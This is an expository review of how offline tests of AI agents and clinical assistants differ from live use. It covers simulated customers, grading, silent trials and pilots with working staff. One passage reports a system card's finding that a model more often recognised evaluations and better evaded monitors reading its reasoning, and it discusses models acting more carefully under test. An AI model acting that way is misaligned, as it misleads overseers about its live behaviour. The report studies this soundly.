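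In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer across 165 tasks, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The AI agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

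The simulators gave more information than people did, and gave it sooner. In one conversation about returning an air purifier, the simulated customer wrote full sentences and finished in three turns, while the person took eight and gave details only when asked. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's messages. It used polite phrases in 49.0% of messages, compared with 15.3% for people. When something went wrong, simulators tended to suggest another approach, while people were more likely to repeat themselves or complain. These counts rely on matching words and phrases, so they are approximate.

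Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of how closely simulated users resemble real people into an index from 0 to 100. Four measures cover behaviour, one covers ratings of the agent, and one covers the agent's success rates. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, though the 31 simulators don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

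An average success rate can hide large errors. To measure them, researchers group the tasks by difficulty and calculate

calibration error = Σ w_b × |s_b − h_b|

where s_b is the agent's success rate with simulated users on tasks in group b, h_b is its success rate with people on those tasks, and w_b is the group's share of the total. Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, overestimates and underestimates don't cancel.

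*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench's shop tasks, using the older GPT-4o as the AI agent. The researchers ran the tasks five times with a simulated customer, then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five, so the simulated success rate on the chosen tasks was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages were close because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks that had failed in every simulated run, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, while on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

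Part of the error on the hardest tasks would probably appear in a rerun of the same simulator, because some tasks fail five times in a row through bad luck. Bad luck does not explain the result for moderately difficult tasks. A simulator can therefore be too pessimistic about one kind of request and too optimistic about another, which matters to an organisation deciding which requests to automate.

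The error also depended on who the customers were. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The gap in success remained after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, with no statistically significant differences between countries. A test with one standard simulated customer would not have shown the gap between the two American groups.

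Testing with simulated customers can also mislead developers about what needs fixing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers to the AI agent alone and 40.0% to the customer alone. For the failures with people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A team that works only from failures with simulated customers may therefore concentrate on the agent's own mistakes and neglect its handling of confused or incomplete requests. However, the human participants were following written instructions about an invented order, and some of their errors may come from misreading those instructions. Customers with real orders would have no such instructions to misread.

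When Seshadri and colleagues changed the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the same AI agent's success rate on the full set of 115 shop tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. A team that updates its simulator between two tests could mistake the higher score for an improvement in its product.

Instructing simulators to act more like people has had mixed results so far. Zhou and colleagues told a simulator based on GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But it became too hesitant, and its overall score for likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced the calibration error for some of the groups where it was largest.

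### Simulated ratings

Simulated users often rate the service too, and their bias depends on the question. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 and the human participants rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the AI agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, but rated task completion slightly lower than the participants did.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar split among shoppers in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*. They had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to simulate each person from a profile of their background, habits and personality. The simulated shoppers took about as many turns as the people (2.1 against 1.9 on average), but clicked on more recommendations and asked more of the suggested follow-up questions. They reported less satisfaction with the product they had chosen (3.97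 out of 5 against 4.5). Yet in written comments they rarely criticised Rufus, while people complained of seeing too few options or being shown clothes for the wrong sex.

A person and their simulated counterpart chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. That figure probably understates the simulation's accuracy, because Amazon sells many nearly identical monitors and jackets, and the researchers did not test how often the same person would choose the same item twice. People and their counterparts agreed closely on whether to buy at all, but that agreement is also uninformative because nearly every session ended with a product in the basket. The paper contradicts itself about whether people or simulated shoppers more strongly preferred Rufus to ordinary search, so it provides no usable evidence on that question.

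Automatic scores can disagree with people too. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench scored as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it scored as successes were failures or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement comes from known faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring. Some may also arise because customers can't see the database, so they may leave satisfied before discovering that the agent changed the wrong order. Neither the automatic score nor the customer's rating is therefore enough on its own to measure success.

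Neither of the τ-bench studies shows whether simulated users would rank two AI agents correctly, because each tested people with only one agent. If simulated customers raised every agent's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. But they could give a larger boost to an agent that works well when customers give complete information and badly when it has to ask for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same.

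### Personal context and signs of a test

The same model can also answer the same question differently in a test and in live use, because live systems often add information about the user. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and returned the answers. The researchers sent the same prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the developer interface, which gives the model no information about the user.

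When one prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers from the developer interface but only 35% of those from people's accounts. Patagonia fell from 91% to 37%. This variety may be an improvement, since recommendations ought to depend on who is asking. Variety is harder to defend on factual questions, and people's accounts produced all four possible answers to one multiple-choice medical question. That result is weak evidence of how often personal context causes errors, because the study used only four benchmark questions, all selected for answers that already varied. Consumer apps may also differ from the developer interface in ways other than personal history.

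A larger test used 514 questions from a standard knowledge benchmark, with simulated profiles and chat histories added. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with this added context than in any run without it. Both models' scores varied across ten simulated users by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public ranking. The amount of variation will differ for newer models, but if the live assistant reads a customer's earlier chats or a clinician's notes, the test should supply them too.

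A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026).

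Such signs do not show how much the model's behaviour changes. But if the model is more careful when it detects a likely test, offline results will overstate how careful it is in live use, and more tests of the same kind will not correct the error. Simulated customers could make tests easier to recognise because their messages are longer and more polite than real ones, although none of the studies of simulated users tested this. Replaying real customers' messages would remove that clue, but a model might still recognise a test from an invented company or an implausible database.

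### Public benchmarks and an organisation's own tasks

Two models can have nearly equal benchmark scores and still differ greatly on the work an organisation needs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared six recent models on tasks from its own work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. When Epoch's staff graded the work by hand against the standard they expect of employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the models fully met the standard on any task.

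The benchmark index would have given an organisation no reason to prefer either of these two models. The 17-point gap applies to one research group's tasks and could be smaller or reversed in a call centre. Epoch's grading was still an offline test, since it scored what the models produced, not what employees achieved with their help. The models also rated their own output above better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about using a model to grade itself.

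The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the same applications in several ways in the pilot of its ARIA programme (NIST, 2025). Each application planned meals, planned journeys or gave spoiler-free information about television series. "Model testing" used a fixed list of prompts, with only eight for the meal planner. In "red teaming", people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by suggesting a recipe with an ingredient the user could not eat. In "field testing", people used the application for its ordinary purpose and filled in a questionnaire. Annotators labelled 508 conversations, and NIST combined their labels with the questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10.

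In two of NIST's examples, model testing with fixed prompts made one application look riskier than ordinary use did in field testing, and the other safer. A meal planner had a risk score of 6.30 in model testing and 2.80 in field testing, while a journey planner scored 0.72 and 2.36. The questionnaires, which only the tests with people had, could explain part of the difference, but the annotators' labels alone show the same pattern. In all three of NIST's examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores, so a good result in one test can't offset a bad one in another.

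NIST warns against comparing the scores of different applications, since each had a different task. It concludes only that it is possible to collect these three kinds of evidence and combine them in a way that others can inspect. The pilot does not show which test best predicts harm. In a questionnaire, NIST asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the trip, but not what happened if they did.

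### Offline scores that did track live results

Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report much better agreement between offline and live scores at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers. Their main example is an AI agent that answers customers who ask where their new bank card is. To test it offline, Nubank used language models as judges to check for specific failures, such as not checking the delivery data or mishandling a card replacement. Three operations analysts labelled example conversations, and Nubank tuned the judges' instructions to match the majority view. On examples set aside for testing, the judges were right 73% to 89% of the time on the four checks with reported results.

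Nubank then compared successive versions, numbered V0 (the baseline) to V10, in live use, starting each with 1% of traffic. It measured satisfaction by how likely customers were to recommend the service after a contact. V8 and V10 reduced the average failure rate offline by about 20 to 25 percentage points and had the largest gains in satisfaction, with a rise of 37 points. V6 barely improved on either measure. The share of customers who solved their problem without a human worker also rose by 29 points in this deployment, so the AI agent did not raise its ratings just by passing difficult customers to workers.

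This is evidence that an offline test can guide development, but it comes from only eleven related versions of one AI agent, and Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong without giving a coefficient. V0 could only search for information and transfer the customer, while later versions could look up a delivery and order a replacement card. Almost any sensible test would favour those additions, so the correlation is weaker evidence that the judges can pick the better of two similar versions. In one closer comparison, a version built on GPT-5 had fewer failures than one built on GPT-4.1 on every check except conciseness, and it also did better with customers.

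Nubank used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions before release. Such selection usually weakens a correlation between offline and live results by narrowing the range of scores, and does not by itself create one. V6 offers a little evidence that a poor offline result means a poor live one. But customers never rated the rejected versions, so the data cannot show whether the judges also rejected some good ones.

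Across Nubank's other services, the size of an offline gain did not predict the size of the live gain. For an AI agent that helps customers with overdue debt, the failure rate measured by the judges fell by only 3.5 percentage points, yet satisfaction rose by 40 points. For an agent that answers questions about credit limits, two types of failure fell by about 15 and 11 points, and satisfaction rose by 4.5. Each service had its own checks, so the figures are not directly comparable. An organisation would therefore need its own record of offline and live results to predict live gains from offline ones.

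Nubank's setting also makes offline and live results more likely to agree. Its tests came from its own customers' conversations, and staff could revise the tests when live results revealed a problem. The AI agent spoke directly to customers. When an assistant advises workers instead, a better suggestion helps only if the worker uses it, so offline gains may carry over less well to live use.

The other example comes from online sales. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, tested Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, on benchmarks and then on 100 live websites from May to September 2026. On a benchmark with simulated customers, Javo scored 7.01 out of 10, and the best general-purpose model scored 6.21. The websites randomly assigned some visitors to Javo and others to an AI agent built on GPT-5.2, with the same interface and tools. Among visitors who started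 a chat, the share who bought, booked or became a qualified lead was 21.6% higher with Javo (95% interval 16.9% to 26.3%).

The benchmark and the field experiment therefore agreed on which model was better. However, only these two models had both kinds of score, so there was a 50% chance of agreement by luck. Tannenbaum is also the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed.

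Javo's results against human sellers fit the benchmark less well. On the benchmark, human sellers with one to three years' experience scored 6.13, slightly below the best general-purpose model. If simulated customers were a reliable guide, Javo should have outsold ordinary sales staff by about as much as it outsold the other model. But on 20 websites with staffed chat, where staff had a median of about two years in the job, Javo and the human sellers did almost equally well. With Javo, 11.26% of chatting visitors bought, booked or became a lead, compared with 11.20% with human sellers. The 95% interval for the relative difference ran from 5.0% worse to 6.0% better for Javo.

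Tannenbaum's plan counted Javo as no worse than people if it was up to 10% worse, but the limit in the results is 7%. The interval satisfies both limits, so the conclusion holds either way. The mismatch between the benchmark and website results has several possible explanations, since the sellers were different people and visitors knew whether they were chatting with an AI. People may also sell better to real customers than to a language model playing one, in which case the benchmark would underrate the workers an organisation is thinking of assisting or replacing.

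## Prepared cases and silent trials

An organisation can test an assistant with real workers or live cases without letting its advice affect any customer or patient. Prepared-case experiments leave out the queue and consequences of real work, and silent trials leave out the worker's reaction to the advice. In a study at two Nigerian clinics, health workers used an assistant's advice to plan care for real patients, and physicians then provided the actual care.

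### Experiments with wrong advice

How much an assistant helps depends partly on v, the share of its wrong suggestions that workers adopt. Researchers can seldom measure v from live records, because nobody knows at the time which suggestions are wrong. In an experiment, they can measure it by planting the errors themselves.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

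Wrong advice from a language model has also lowered physicians' scores, though by less. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians. Those given error-free advice averaged 84.9% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

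Both studies compare wrong advice with right advice, so neither shows how much worse participants did than they would have done with no assistant. Part of the difference arises because right advice improved their performance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* offers a better comparison because the researchers hid the AI's suggestions in some consultations. When the suggestion was wrong, the physician's diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases where the physician could see it and in 19 of 47 where it was hidden. Many of the errors that look like automation bias were therefore ones that physicians also made on their own. The remaining difference of about 16 percentage points could be due to chance.

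Another way to separate the two is to have each person answer alone first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers from CORA. This assistant, built on Llama-4 Scout, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong answers were the model's own. Physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers.

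In the 171 decisions where the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. In the 48 where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35.4%. These rates are u and v in the joint-accuracy formula, about 0.64 and 0.35, so the physicians accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice. They still did worse than CORA, which by the study's counts was right in 87.5% of the decisions. Their errors also overlapped with CORA's. Alone, they were right on 73% of the questions CORA got right and 52% of those it got wrong, a pattern similar to the endoscopists' in the study of colorectal lesions.

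Physicians were more willing to change their minds when a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Before giving a final answer, each physician judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's. If at least one seemed to, physicians adopted right answers 76.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% otherwise. But they also abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when none did. Trusting a supportive citation was usually sensible, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, however, because physicians already persuaded by an answer may have read its sources more generously.

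The value of v also varies with the profession and the task. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting them less, on average, than correct ones. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have made their decisions look better than they were. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice of any kind. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect advice separately, some of which found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. An organisation that tests an assistant on its most senior staff may therefore underestimate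 v for everyone else.

### Drafts of messages to patients

When the assistant writes a draft, the worker has to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited a language model's drafts of others, and told the model how to change its drafts of the rest. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what patients expected. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly but introduced errors. The study had few doctors and no planted errors, so it can't provide a reliable value for v. It suggests that a test that counts only caught mistakes would miss much of what editors do.

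Records of real correspondence offer some evidence of which errors reviewers miss. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to compare 132 drafts that clinicians used with 1,438 that they discarded. The checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so clinicians tended to use the better ones. A few kinds of error were more common in the used drafts. For example, failures to direct a patient to more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more frequent. Such omissions may be harder to spot than false statements, but 1.1 points is only one or two of the 132 drafts. A prepared-case experiment could test this by planting equal numbers of omissions and false statements.

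### The missing workload

Participants in these experiments have no other patients waiting. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reproduced one part of normal work by testing pathology experts with and without time pressure. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI estimate and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong AI advice led experts to reverse a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. This rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the final estimates were further from the truth under pressure. These figures are descriptive, without a statistical test.

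The 7% is much lower than v would be, because the 560 assessments include all those in which the advice was right or agreed with the expert. The experts changed their judgement to follow contradictory advice only 67 times, but 38 of those changes were for the worse.

Errors are also far more common in most of these experiments than they should be in a product ready for launch. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings by three different language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to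 13.9). This group saw both cues together, so the trial doesn't show which cue helped.

Traffic lights could be much less useful where errors are rare. Suppose they flag 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. If half of the advice is wrong, as in the trial, 89% of the flags are correct, but if only 2% is wrong, that falls to 14%.

Frequent errors probably also keep participants alert, while a worker who has seen two hundred good suggestions in a row may stop checking. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to judge every cited source, which few would do between patients. For both reasons, v is likely to be higher in live work than in experiments. But it could also be lower, because live workers can examine the patient or ask a colleague, and have more reason to be careful when someone could be harmed. An experimental value of v is therefore a rough guide to live work. Prepared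 cases are better suited to comparing two ways of presenting the same advice, as Qazi and colleagues did, because the artificial conditions affect both groups.

### The infant kidney model

A silent trial tests whether an assistant works on cases as they arrive, in the form the organisation's systems deliver them. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe in detail the infant kidney software mentioned earlier, which was developed by a team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Infants with a swollen kidney often have ultrasound scans every few months for several years, and sometimes painful tests, before doctors know whether an obstruction requires surgery. The software uses ultrasound images to estimate the probability of an obstruction, so that doctors might decide sooner.

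The researchers measured its performance mainly by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one obstructed kidney and one unobstructed kidney at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the obstructed one the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Here s₁ is the score of the obstructed kidney and s₀ is the score of the unobstructed one. For example, if three obstructed kidneys score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two unobstructed ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the model scores the obstructed kidney higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

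A clinic also needs a cut-off above which it treats a kidney as probably obstructed. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of unobstructed ones below it. The team aimed for 90% sensitivity when choosing the cut-off, because missing an obstruction would be especially harmful.

From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on scans from current clinic visits and hid its predictions from the doctors treating the children. The AUC was 0.50, down from 0.90 on stored images, and the model scored every kidney above the cut-off.

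| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, with age and side added to the model | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, saved as JPEG files | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Same scans, with both changes | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after both changes and retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

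The team found three differences between the stored and live data. The children in the silent trial were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% against 36%). The stored images were also JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, while the new ones were PNG files, which keep it. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. Converting the new images to JPEG first raised the AUC to 0.84, so the file format accounted for nearly all of the loss.

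The team had used the first trial's scans to find the fault, so the 0.85 is not an independent result. The second silent trial, with 711 new kidney scans from 202 children, is better evidence that the repair worked. But the recovery was less complete than the AUC alone suggests. At the chosen cut-off, the model would still have flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys in the second trial. Since only 75 of the 711 scans showed an obstruction, about four in five flags would have been false alarms.

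Hiding the predictions also prevented the kind of performative prediction described earlier. A kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, and surgeons who saw a high score might have been more likely to operate.

### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

A silent trial can also help an organisation decide how to configure a product that already works. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports on seven hospital trusts that ran the Annalise chest X-ray system silently in June and July 2024. The system can detect 124 findings, such as a mass or a collapsed lung, and each site has to choose in advance which findings will move an X-ray to the front of the reporting queue.

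The team used the 13,802 X-rays from the silent trial to count how many each choice would move forward. To measure how many cancers the system would catch, it ran the system on stored X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. It couldn't use the silent trial's X-rays for this because few patients have lung cancer and a diagnosis can take months.

| Findings that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | Live X-rays moved forward | Flagged X-rays per cancer (estimated) |
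|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 12 |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 23 |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 39 |

The trusts' clinicians chose the 32 findings. Using all 41 would have flagged only 18 more of the 1,282 known cancers but moved 16% more of all live X-rays forward. A benchmark made up mostly of cancer cases would not have shown this increase.

The last column is less certain because it assumes that 1% of the live X-rays showed a detectable cancer. The stored X-rays included only cancers where the original radiology report had described an abnormality, so the results don't show whether the system finds cancers that radiologists miss. The clinicians chose the findings using the same data that the paper uses to measure how well those findings perform. Two of the paper's authors worked for companies that supplied the technology. The share of X-rays moved forward is the most certain result because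 the team counted it directly.

That count does not measure how much sooner patients would get a diagnosis. If radiologists read a fifth of the X-rays first, the others may wait longer, and radiologists may also read an X-ray less carefully when the system hasn't flagged it. A silent trial can't show either effect. But it can reveal unreadable formats, missing fields and slow responses, because the software receives real files at the real pace of work. Yousef and colleagues include response time and data compatibility among the things a silent trial can test.

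Silent trials show less about assistants that take part in conversations. A call centre could have an assistant draft a reply to each customer message, then compare the draft with the worker's reply. This could reveal drafts that were late or based on the wrong order record but, like a test on stored chats, could not show how customers would have responded to them.

### Reading the notes and seeing the patient

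*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which health workers received advice from a language model while they were seeing patients, at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The 21 health workers had a three-year diploma and normally worked under a nurse or physician. In each of 660 visits, a health worker took the patient's history, wrote a care plan, received the model's comments on it through the record system, and revised the plan.

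A physician then assessed the patient separately and provided the treatment. Research staff also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. That evening or the next day, the physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. Until 25 February, a software error caused physicians always to see the original plan first. The analysis of ratings therefore covers only the 491 later visits, about 450 of which had complete ratings.

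Health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of the plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. In 95% of visits, they reported that the advice helped them provide better care. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, which left plenty of room for improvement. But assistance reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval, from a reduction of about 4 points to an increase of 2, excludes a large improvement on this measure. The share of plans lacking a necessary drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the revised plans included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

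Three academic physicians then reviewed the written notes for 59 of the patients, with two reviewers for each patient. In their ratings, the share of plans with errors was 15.8 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the originals. The on-site physicians, who had seen the patients, recorded a drop of only 3.6 points for the same 59. This difference between the two groups of physicians is less certain than the main result, because the researchers had picked patients whose plans the on-site physicians rated as especially harmful or as much changed by the advice. The sample was also small, so the interval around the 3.6-point drop runs roughly from a 13-point drop to a 6-point rise.

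One reason to expect such a gap is that reviewers who read notes mainly check whether the plan fits the record. A language model can improve that fit even if the health worker forgot to ask about an important symptom. But these reviewers also had the physician's note and the test results, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model led health workers to do more for these patients, and the reviewers expected more benefit from this than the on-site physicians did.

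The reviewers had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that the patients would keep up the treatment, or that it would help with the problem that had brought them in. The researchers' instructions to the model described high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient showed signs of a severe heart condition. Even so, the sample response in the paper begins with a patient's blood pressure. The two groups of doctors may therefore have disagreed about what the visit was for, and anyone designing a test would need to settle that before scoring the advice.

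The laboratory results, which don't depend on either group's opinion, were mixed. After the advice, health workers ordered 30 fewer malaria tests, most of which would have been negative, though one would have been positive. The model's advice in that case was to treat only after a positive test, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. Health workers also ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary tract infection, and each set of extra tests produced one positive result. By comparison, 11% of all patients screened for anaemia had an abnormal result, so the model did not direct the extra anaemia tests to the right people. The share of cases with inappropriate treatment for the three conditions barely changed. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare, so it had little chance of showing a benefit from finding more malaria.

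### Which advice the health workers followed

The model recommended 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the recommendations by whether they would bring the plan closer to the physician's, and to check which ones the health worker followed. By this measure, 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. Health workers followed 34% of all recommendations. Dividing the numbers followed by the numbers made gives rough equivalents of u and v.

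| Kind of recommendation | Followed if closer to the physician's plan | Followed if further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All, including history and examination | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the health workers barely distinguished helpful from unhelpful recommendations, although they had been trained to treat the advice as possibly wrong. The dermatology physicians, by comparison, adopted right answers nearly twice as often as wrong ones. The health workers told helpful from unhelpful recommendations fairly well for prescriptions and patient advice but hardly at all for laboratory tests, which is consistent with the extra tests that came back negative. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, however, and some recommendations that moved away from it may have been good.

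Part of the problem was the health workers' notes. When the researchers reran the model with the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, helpful recommendations on drugs and tests rose from 0.86 to 0.98 per patient, and unhelpful ones fell from 0.92 to 0.83. Better notes would help, but most of the unhelpful recommendations would remain.

The health workers also knew that researchers were watching and that their plans would not be carried out. Patients could not press them for a drug, and prescribing more would not raise the clinic's income. Most of the health workers wrote plans that made treatment depend on a positive test. In ordinary practice, there might be more unnecessary prescriptions for an assistant to prevent, but it would have to persuade health workers whose patients were asking for the drug.

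## Pilots with working staff

Workers' reactions in a live pilot are evidence of both how good the assistant's advice is and how well the assistant fits their work. The UK government's Incubator for AI follows a common sequence, described in *i.AI's approach to evaluation*. It starts with interviews, surveys and early usage data, and later aims for randomised trials or similar comparisons. A pilot without a control group can work well for finding problems, but it is a poor way to measure benefits.

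### Four kinds of feedback at Airbnb

Each worker in Airbnb's pilot gave feedback on about 11 cases a day. The assistant ran on Mistral's Mixtral 8×7B model.

Workers saw the two draft replies in random order and marked one as slightly better, better or significantly better. When the drafts come from two versions of the assistant, this compares the versions on the same message with the same worker, so neither benefits from easier cases. But the better draft may still be bad, so Airbnb also asked whether workers adopted a draft and why. Workers' scores for the relevance of the retrieved documents help developers tell whether the assistant failed to find the right policy or failed to apply it. Workers also listed missing knowledge, which could include unwritten practices that a test on stored documents can't reveal.

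Preference and adoption provided different information, since workers may like a reply without being willing to send it. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the model on clearly preferred replies, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation score, which measures the overlap between the sources cited by the model and those cited by people, fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred replies that workers had also adopted, the helpfulness score was 0.718 and the citation score was 0.137.

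Airbnb also checked the feedback against the replies that workers sent. A human reviewer and a language model looked for contradictions, such as a worker who rejected a draft for its formatting and then used the same formatting. By this check, live feedback was more consistent than offline feedback. Agreement rose from 63.5% to 83.2% for preferences, from 72.1% to 77.5% for adoption and from 43.6% to 92.3% for relevance. Better software may explain some of the rise, since much of the offline work used spreadsheets. In a follow-up with about 2,000 cases, agreement for preferences was only about 67%, whether workers gave feedback during the conversation or afterwards.

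In the follow-up, timing had a clear effect on agreement only for missing knowledge. Agreement was 76.5% when workers listed it during the conversation and 63.9% when they listed it later. Workers may later forget which policy they had to look up. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend recording missing knowledge immediately if the customer can wait, and leaving the other questions until after the reply.

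Airbnb retrained the whole system on the live feedback and, for comparison, on the offline feedback.

| Measure | Original | Retrained on offline feedback | Retrained on live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation score | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
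| Correct replies | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

Offline feedback alone produced between 40% and 70% of each gain. The table may also exaggerate the advantage of live feedback, because the test set came from the most recent tenth of that feedback. A model trained on earlier answers to the same questions, given through the same form, would probably do better on it. Live feedback was more clearly an advantage for speed, since an update took weeks instead of three months.

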